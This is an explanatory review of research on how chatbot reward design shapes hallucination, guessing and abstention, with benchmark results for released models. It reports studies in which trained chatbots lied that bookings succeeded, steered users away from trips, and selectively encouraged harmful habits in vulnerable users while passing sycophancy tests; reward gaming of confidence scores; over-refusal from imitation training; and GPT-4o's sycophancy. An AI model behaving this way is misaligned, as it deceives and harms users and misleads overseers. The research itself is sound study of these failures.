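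Liang and colleagues also checked whether this shopping training affected truthfulness elsewhere. These are accuracy scores for Llama 3 on two sets of hallucination tests:

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average of four tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
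| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Hindsight feedback gave the best result on every test, though its lead over the original model was sometimes only one or two points. Immediate feedback hardly changed the TrustLLM average, so most of the gap between the two methods there comes from the improvement with hindsight. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in someone else's reply. It doesn't test the model's own statements, and random guessing would score 0.5.

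In a test with 200 people, participants at first rated the immediate-feedback assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight assistant 3.69. After they learned what they had bought, the immediate-feedback assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight assistant's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. A developer who had only the first ratings could not have known that the immediate-feedback assistant was worse.

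In the earlier arithmetic, showing the outcome raises d, the chance that a rater notices an error. The outcome is easy to show in the marketplace because a table lists every feature. A simulator without the coffee machine's manual could not determine whether the steam button works. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator's mistakes would not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead the user. However, those mistakes would not teach the chatbot the correct procedure either.

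### When the user can still be fooled

In the coffee machine example, the failed guess scored badly over three turns only because the user noticed the light and said so. When a user can't see that advice has failed, they might remain satisfied, and a false guess could total 2.4, more than the honest question.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. As in the *Machine Bullshit* marketplace, the chatbot had the correct information.

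The training could also produce different behaviour for different users. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made 2% of users reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. It performed no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

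Adding safety examples during training helped little, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. Filtering out one kind of deception can therefore leave a reward for another kind that is harder to detect.

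The study shows that positive feedback from a user is a poor training target when the user can't see what happened or rewards bad advice, and extending the conversation removes neither problem. The main experiments lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the study doesn't show that longer conversations make manipulation worse.

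Training on paid raters' judgements carries less risk of this targeting, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues make an exception for raters who talk to the chatbot themselves, as Anthropic's raters did, since their messages may reveal something about them.

### What the studies measured, and who played the user

Only two of the six studies tested false claims directly, and neither did so in long, open-ended conversations.

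| Study | User in training | Main measures | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Simulated student or car buyer | Preferred conversations, sale price | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated user or stored questions | Preferred replies or conversations | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users with known answers | Answer accuracy, number of turns | Wrong final answers only |
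| Wu and colleagues | Simulated user with a task | Task success, satisfaction, time | Not counted separately |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customer | Value of decisions, satisfaction, regret | Hallucination tests |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, some easily influenced | Ratings, harmful behaviour | Lies about bookings |

None of these studies had people judge the chatbots' conversations during training, so the results depend on how closely the simulators resemble real users. Zhang and colleagues trained with one simulator and tested with another, to avoid fitting the chatbot to one simulator's habits. Williams and colleagues replaced their usual simulator in one setting because its feedback was not realistic enough. They acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent typical users in every setting, but consider it plausible for a minority of users.

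The tests with people support the simulated results on satisfaction with CollabLLM and on the value of hindsight in shopping. But the simulated shoppers mostly gave the top rating to the Llama 2 assistant trained on immediate feedback, while real participants rated its Llama 3 counterpart 3.74 out of 5. The models were different, so this is only a hint that simulated users are easier to please.

Simulated users may also be better than real users at finding errors. The simulated user in the NLTK example had a full description of the task, so it could object when the code did something else. A real user with only a rough idea of what they need might accept the same code, and the chatbot would then not be penalized for its false assumption.

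## Experiments that reward accuracy and admitting ignorance

If a chatbot learns to guess confidently because of its reward, it should learn to stop under a different one. Several research groups have tested this by changing the scores for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions while keeping the starting model and the questions the same. In most of these experiments, the scores come from an answer key or an automatic checker rather than from raters. The results show how strongly guessing depends on the reward, but not how raters would have scored the same replies.

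### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a version of Schulman's argument about example answers that the model doesn't know. They propose that a model can't learn from such examples why the answer fits the question, but can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer usually goes with such questions. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

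Researchers asked a pretrained Llama 2 model each trivia question 12 times and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first was trained on correct answers to every question. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and the third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random. As new questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training on "I don't know" labels therefore helped only when they were attached to questions that the model itself couldn't answer, as Schulman's argument predicts.

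The same researchers ran the test with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. They used two versions of the reward, which differed only in the score for abstaining. In the first, abstaining also lost 3 points, so a guess could never score lower than "I don't know". In the second, abstaining scored 0, so guessing had a higher expected score only if the guess had more than a 60% chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first version guessed and the model trained with the second abstained.

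### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar detail

Reward models also give unfamiliar answers a default score, which depends on their training data. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on data in which all the unfamiliar answers were correct gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, while one trained on data in which they were all false gave low scores.

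Careful raters would not prevent this, just as favoring accurate biographies in training did not stop Lin and colleagues' chatbot from inventing details. If raters favor a correct reset procedure for a coffee machine that the reward model has no information about, the model may learn only that precise instructions deserve a high score.

The researchers' remedy is a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar content. They trained it on replies from the pretrained model it was built from. That model's replies on unfamiliar topics are mostly false, so the unfamiliar examples in the training data mostly have low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on replies from GPT-3.5, which can include true details that a smaller model can't verify. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of replies, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for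 each false one.

In biographies, the average share of true facts was 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of book and film plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two reinforcement-learning models produced roughly the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward mostly removed false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog owned by a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and nearly right, as it was a television series.

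This remedy still needs accurate labels, because scores from raters who missed the errors would make the reward model generous again.

### Scoring abstentions separately from errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes. The binary scheme gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-way scheme gave abstentions 0 instead of −1. The study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

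Suppose the chatbot gives four answers to a question, of which one is correct, two are wrong and one is "I don't know":

| Answer | Binary reward | Adjustment | Three-way reward | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

The binary reward discourages the abstention as much as the errors. If the group had contained three wrong answers and one abstention, the binary reward would have given all four −1 and training would have changed nothing, whereas the three-way reward would have strongly encouraged the abstention. In general, the three-way reward makes abstaining more likely whenever the wrong answers in a group outnumber the correct ones, which is the 50% threshold from the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues.

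The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. Each cell in the table lists the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged across the four sets.

| Training | From memory | With retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 37.7, 54.1, 8.2 |
| RLHF | 20.7, 57.8, 21.5 | 42.9, 49.6, 7.5 |
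| Binary reward | 36.7, 63.3, 0.0 | 52.2, 47.7, 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 | 44.4, 18.8, 36.8 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. It also raised the share of wrong answers by ten percentage points when the model answered from memory. This result provides evidence from training, which Kalai and colleagues' experiment on accuracy scoring lacked. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half, while accuracy barely fell when the model answered from memory and rose when it had documents.

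RLHF, which the researchers included as a comparison, had mixed effects. Wrong answers became rarer when the model had documents and more common when it didn't, even though the model abstained more in the second case. With a Qwen model of similar size, RLHF changed the share of wrong answers by only about one percentage point in either direction.

The model abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. On the questions used for training, with documents, it abstained 15% of the time when the reward was minus half a point, 24% when it was zero and 34% when it was half a point. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, while correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%. It's hard to explain this pattern by anything except the reward. The benefit was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average share of wrong answers with documents fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

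Teaching a model to abstain by imitation caused much more over-refusal than the three-way reward did. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to say "I don't know" to questions the original had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, which was not part of that training, the copy abstained on 91% of problems, although the original got 83% right. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

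### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

A fixed score of 0 treats every abstention alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, found that Llama 3 sometimes abstained on questions that it answered correctly in most other attempts. They therefore made the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the same group:

abstention reward = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

Here q is the estimated probability that the model, when it answers this question, is right less than half the time. The method starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the sampled answers. If three answers are wrong and one is right, q is about 81% and an abstention earns 0.31. If three are right and one is wrong, an abstention loses 0.31. The method also deducts up to half a point more for a wrong answer when the model gave its words high probabilities.

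The scores in the paper imply the following average shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on three sets of questions with retrieved documents:

| Reward | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 53.8%, 46.1%, 0.1% | 55.3%, 44.7%, 0.0% |
| Fixed three-way | 42.2%, 20.3%, 37.5% | 38.3%, 22.9%, 38.8% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0%, 14.2%, 49.8% | 40.0%, 19.2%, 40.8% |

CalibraRL made fewer errors than the fixed reward with both models, but it also abstained more, and with Llama 3 it gave fewer correct answers. Llama 3 abstained on 50% of questions with the adaptive reward, and on 46% when the researchers set the abstention reward back to 0 and kept the rest of the method. The adaptive reward may have moved abstentions towards questions the model was likely to get wrong, since the answers it gave were more often right, but the figures don't show how many abstentions were needless.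 CalibraRL reduced calibration error by an average of 31% compared with the original models, although this measures the models' internal probabilities and not the confidence expressed in their answers.

### Gaming a reward for stated confidence

A chatbot could give its best answer with a percentage for its confidence, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. PPO-M and PPO-C adjust stated confidence without checking which answers are true. Other methods use an answer key and reward confidence that matches correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some of these rewards give a model an incentive to answer wrongly.

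One common design takes the squared gap between confidence and outcome, known as the Brier score. With confidence c between 0 and 1, the rewards are:

correct answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²
wrong answer: −kc²

Suppose k is 2 and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer and honestly stating 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with zero confidence, earns 0. With k at 2, the wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With k at 1, giving the best answer with honest confidence earns on average the square of its chance of being right, here 0.09, so it is always better than giving a wrong answer on purpose.

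The researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions with source texts, two of which they removed at random to make some questions harder. The table shows accuracy by difficulty. The logarithmic reward penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
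| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k at 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the arithmetic predicts. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting an answer. Such a reply misleads nobody, but it is less helpful. On one set of mathematics problems, the reward with k at 2 did almost no harm, while on another it brought accuracy close to zero, so a developer who tested only the first set would have missed the problem.

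Tan and colleagues also found that rewarding correctness alone tended to leave models the most overconfident. On the first set of mathematics problems, the reward with k at 1 produced good calibration at nearly the same accuracy. CalibraRL's reward takes another approach. It always scores an abstention above a wrong answer, because a wrong answer earns at most −1 and an abstention earns at least −0.5.

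### Problems revealed over several turns

All of these experiments used single questions. In a dialogue, a chatbot may answer before the user has supplied all the necessary information, and its wrong attempt then stays in the conversation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, addressed this with a method called RLAAR. They split mathematics problems and programming tasks into as many as five pieces and revealed one per turn. The model replied at every turn, but only its last reply earned a reward, 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. In a tenth of the conversations, they withheld some of the pieces, and the model earned the reward only by abstaining.

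A model that starts with five-piece problems rarely solves one, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum:

1. Train on complete problems and record the average reward.
2. Split the problems into two pieces. Add another piece each time the average reward reaches 80% of the recorded level, up to five.
3. Vary the number of pieces at random.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was tested on four kinds of task. Before training, its accuracy when the parts of a problem were spread over several turns was 62.6% of its accuracy when it received them all at once. After training, the ratio was 75.1%. The share of unsolvable conversations in which the model recognised that it couldn't answer yet rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Training it instead to imitate a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised that share to only 49.0% and left the accuracy ratio almost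 unchanged.

With a smaller Qwen3 model, Li and colleagues varied how many training conversations had missing pieces:

| Conversations with missing pieces | Accuracy kept when information arrives in pieces | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the model abstain less than before training, consistent with the results of the binary reward in TruthRL. Some practice at abstaining also improved accuracy, possibly because fewer premature answers cluttered the conversation. With too much practice, the model abstained on problems it could have solved. The researchers think this happened because abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem.

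RLAAR teaches a model to notice when the user has left something out, which is a different skill from noticing a gap in its own knowledge. A model can tell from the wording of a mathematics problem that a number is missing, but a chatbot can't tell from the user's message that it has never read the manual. The researchers name factual questions as a next step.

### Long answers with every claim checked

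Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, designed rewards for both short and multi-part answers. A correct short answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing earned a higher average reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. Even this small reward for refusing greatly reduced wrong answers on very hard questions. On SimpleQA, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters gave wrong answers 71% of the time before training and 13% after. Before training, it was right less than 3% of the time, well below the 10% at which guessing becomes the better choice.

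For long answers, a second language model split each reply into claims and checked them against a document. The reply scored 1 if the document supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for formatting faults and too little content. When the chatbot had to answer from memory, only the second model had the document.

An all-or-nothing rule favours short replies, as calculated earlier, and the Qwen3 model did write less. The last column below is the product of the other two.

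| Test | Share of claims correct | Claims per reply | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

The change clearly improved the biographies, because the model had been inventing most of what it wrote in them. On the other two tests, most claims had been correct, and the shorter replies left out more true claims than false ones. On LongFact, each reply lost about six correct claims and two incorrect ones. The trained model also refused about 30% of the requests for biographies.

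Wang and colleagues tried two further ways to restore the detail. In the first, the model earned a point when a judge found its reply more informative than the original model's. This did not lengthen the replies, perhaps because the original model's longer replies contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims directly. Replies became longer, but on all three tests this method had the lowest accuracy of those compared.

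*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lost less detail. It gives a reply 1 point if a checker finds nothing that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The share of short answers that were wrong fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers told the trained model to guess anyway, it was about as accurate as it had been before training, so it had learned to hold back doubtful answers without losing knowledge.

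The researchers also tried rewarding the share of claims that were correct. That model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% under the all-or-nothing rule. So the all-or-nothing rule alone doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' model said so much less. Their checker rejected any claim that the document didn't support, while Chen and colleagues' checker rejected only claims that contradicted it. Wang and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Chen and colleagues kept. Either difference could have encouraged shorter replies.

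Rewarding both completeness and truth can also work when the checker has all the relevant facts. *KuaFu*, a system that answers questions about long records of user behaviour, had a checker that could read the full record. According to *KuaFu* (2026), invented content fell from 33.5% to 4.5% of answers and completeness stayed at about 91.5%.

### Errors by automatic checkers

Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize invented details that no web page mentions, because they don't contradict anything. The instruction to hold the steam button for eight seconds would earn the full reward unless one of the retrieved pages described a different procedure. The researchers also dropped any training question for which they found fewer than three pages, which would tend to exclude questions about obscure coffee machines. Wang and colleagues' stricter checker would reject the invented step, but it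 would also reject a true step that its document omitted, and so teach the chatbot to leave such steps out.

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues used a language model to check answers. When they replaced it with simple fixed rules, the chatbot abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. The rules probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. The rater in the earlier arithmetic similarly marked some true claims as errors. Wang and colleagues used one checker for all their training, and an early trial with a different one gave worse results.

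Every method here needs a reference answer, a test program or a document to check replies against. Trivia, mathematics and summaries have one, but requests for advice on a career or a difficult relative usually don't, so developers still depend on someone's judgement of which reply is better.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues included in half of the training prompts an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without that instruction, it never abstained on the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the hidden text that a chatbot receives before the user's first message.

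## Tests and records of released chatbots

Most of the training experiments changed one reward at a time in a fairly small model. Tests of released chatbots measure the combined effect of everything a developer did, including steps it hasn't disclosed, so they are better evidence of how often chatbots tell users false things than of why.

### Checking claims against the sources cited

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. They assembled 950 opening questions, 250 for each of the first three subjects and 200 for programming. A language model played the user, reading the conversation so far and asking natural follow-up questions until the chatbot had replied three times. The messages included an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

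For every subject except programming, an automatic judge then worked through each reply:

1. It picked out the claims that came with a citation, and the researchers sampled five of them.
2. It searched the web, for up to five rounds, and opened the full text of promising sources, including PDFs.
3. It checked whether the cited source existed as described, and whether that source supported the claim.
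4. It counted the claim as a hallucination if either check failed.

In programming, the judge read the whole reply and marked it as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, import or function call. To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other subjects. These are some of the results, as percentages of claims or, for programming, of replies:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
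|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best average, but about 30% of its output still failed. On research questions, searching reduced the share of its claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most of the remaining failures were therefore claims that the cited source didn't support.

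The percentages measure unsupported claims, which are not always false. The judge failed any claim that its source supported only in part, and any citation with a wrong detail such as the year. A true instruction for the coffee machine would fail if the chatbot attributed it to the wrong manual. The judge also skipped expressions of uncertainty when it collected claims, so the test provides little information about how confident the chatbots sounded. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

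Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a developer's report on a model's safety and testing), which gives a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, even without web search. LongFact covers well-documented topics, whereas HalluHard focuses on niche ones.

The scores are also out of date. The researchers published them in February 2026 for models released between August and December 2025, which the leading developers have since replaced. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in every subject, so current models would probably have lower (better) scores, but these figures don't show how much lower.

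### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a chatbot builds on its own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in a chatbot's first reply to a research question it repeated later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%. DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated 16 of 433, or just under 4%. Five of the seven models repeated less than 10%.

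Those shares seem too small for copied references to be the whole explanation. A chatbot can build on an earlier error without citing the same source again, and this count would not include those cases. The questions may also have become harder. The researchers told the model playing the user to ask something "specific and focused", and specific questions about a court case or a drug tend to need details that few documents contain. One could separate the two effects by correcting the chatbot's first reply, keeping the same follow-up questions and checking whether later errors became rarer.

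In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, so longer conversations are not always less reliable. The programming conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or a slow query, which left less room for invented code.

An early error can also be a misreading of the user. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong*, give the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." If the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m.", it rules out the right flight, and everything it proposes afterwards will be wrong. Their method estimates the probability that each of the assistant's earlier inferences excluded what the user wanted. The assistant then keeps the inference, checks it with the user or drops it.

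In free-form conversations, this cut the extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested. But the repair starts only when the user rejects a proposal. Someone who reads an invented court ruling may have no reason to object, unlike a traveller who is offered a flight at the wrong time.

### Answering before the user has finished

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a user gives a chatbot a request in pieces. They took about 600 tasks with complete instructions, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and divided each instruction into short messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours, because 8 melt each hour and he gains only 12. In the divided version, the user first asks only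 how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the numbers one at a time. A chatbot that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.

In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of an instruction per turn. Average scores were 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction all at once. The rewording of the instruction explains little of this drop, because the models kept about 95% of their score when they received all the pieces in a single message. Scores in good runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

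In the mathematics and programming tasks, models scored lower when they answered early. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first full attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer straight away, so early and late attempts could not be compared. The test did not control when models answered, and they may have answered later on easier tasks, which would account for part of the difference.

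Laban and colleagues suggest that when a model answers too early, it fills gaps with assumptions and keeps them even after the user supplies the facts. Answers also tended to get longer as a conversation went on. Even entirely correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions had arrived in pieces. On five of the six tasks, models scored lower in the conversations where they wrote the longest replies.

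This is consistent with raters having rewarded complete-looking answers over clarifying questions. But the researchers didn't compare any model with its pre-RLHF version, and training a model to imitate example replies could produce the same behavior.

Another result suggests that the chatbot's own earlier replies make its later answers worse. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived separately. When the user restated everything in a final message and GPT-4o tried again, its score rose only to 76.6. That message contained all the information GPT-4o needed, so the earlier conversation, including the wrong answers, probably still lowered its score. The 2026 version of the paper by Laban and colleagues reports that a warning at the start that the request might arrive in pieces improved scores by only about 1%.

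The experiment measured whether the chatbot eventually solved the task and did not count false statements along the way. Its simulated user was unusually orderly, since it always supplied all the needed information by the end. The scoring favoured the version of the task divided across turns, because a model got credit for the best of several attempts.

Laban's team later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, according to Provenance Brief (2026). The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement over the earlier 39% may be smaller than it looks because, according to the article, the retest compared divided requests with the same pieces in one message, while the earlier test compared them with the original instruction. Measured against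 the combined pieces, the original drop was about 36%. The headline also attributes the drop to chatting "too long", although the original study found a large drop in conversations of only two messages.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that chatbots that could retrieve documents were still less accurate when a question was spread over several turns, in some cases because they retrieved the right evidence but didn't use it. At least one model, however, kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

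Training can also reduce premature answering. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses imitation to teach a model to wait until the user has finished, then answer as it would have answered the complete request. Accuracy on requests split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. RLAAR achieved something similar with rewards. Evidently either kind of training can weaken the habit, so it is hard to tell from a finished chatbot which kind produced it.

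### How often chatbots guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of 3,000 open questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. For each model, the company reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

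The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and a model that always abstained on those would score 0%.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures are not the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong. For some models, the full breakdown can be calculated from the company's other scores, because its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% correct and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. The other two rows below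 are calculated similarly from the rate and the net score, and are approximate.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, and Carbon had the highest net score. Which is better depends on the penalty for errors, as in the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a correct answer earns 1 point, Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who checks none should prefer Carbon. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differed in the same way on SimpleQA, but those two models came from the same developer.

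Such scores may change what developers aim for. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong, attempting one more raises its expected index only if the chance of being right is above about 65%. If only accuracy counted, any chance of being right would be enough.

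The test is limited as evidence on dialogue because each question is independent of the others, and the rate doesn't distinguish wrong answers that sound certain from those that sound doubtful.

### When user approval entered the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The lecture accompanying Lambert's textbook discusses this update.

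OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

This is the clearest case of a developer blaming human approval for a fault in its own released chatbot. The developer made that diagnosis afterwards, and the update combined several changes, so it did not isolate the effect of approval as an experiment would. The ratings also came from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages, whereas paid raters usually follow instructions and judge replies to someone else's.

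The fault was mainly flattery. OpenAI said the chatbot validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and its reports didn't compare factual errors before and after the update. Flattery and falsehood overlap when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. But the episode doesn't show that user ratings made GPT-4o more likely to invent facts about which the user had no opinion.

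### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the cause of invented answers inside a released model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke down its activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable idea such as a name or a refusal. They traced how features affect one another, then strengthened or suppressed some of them to see whether the answer changed.

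Researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress that group, which allows the model to answer. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, it replied that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

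The same thing can happen without any interference. The model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave the title of a well-known paper by other people. Apparently, it recognised his name, which switched off the default refusal, but did not have a correct title. When the researchers suppressed the features for a known answer strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

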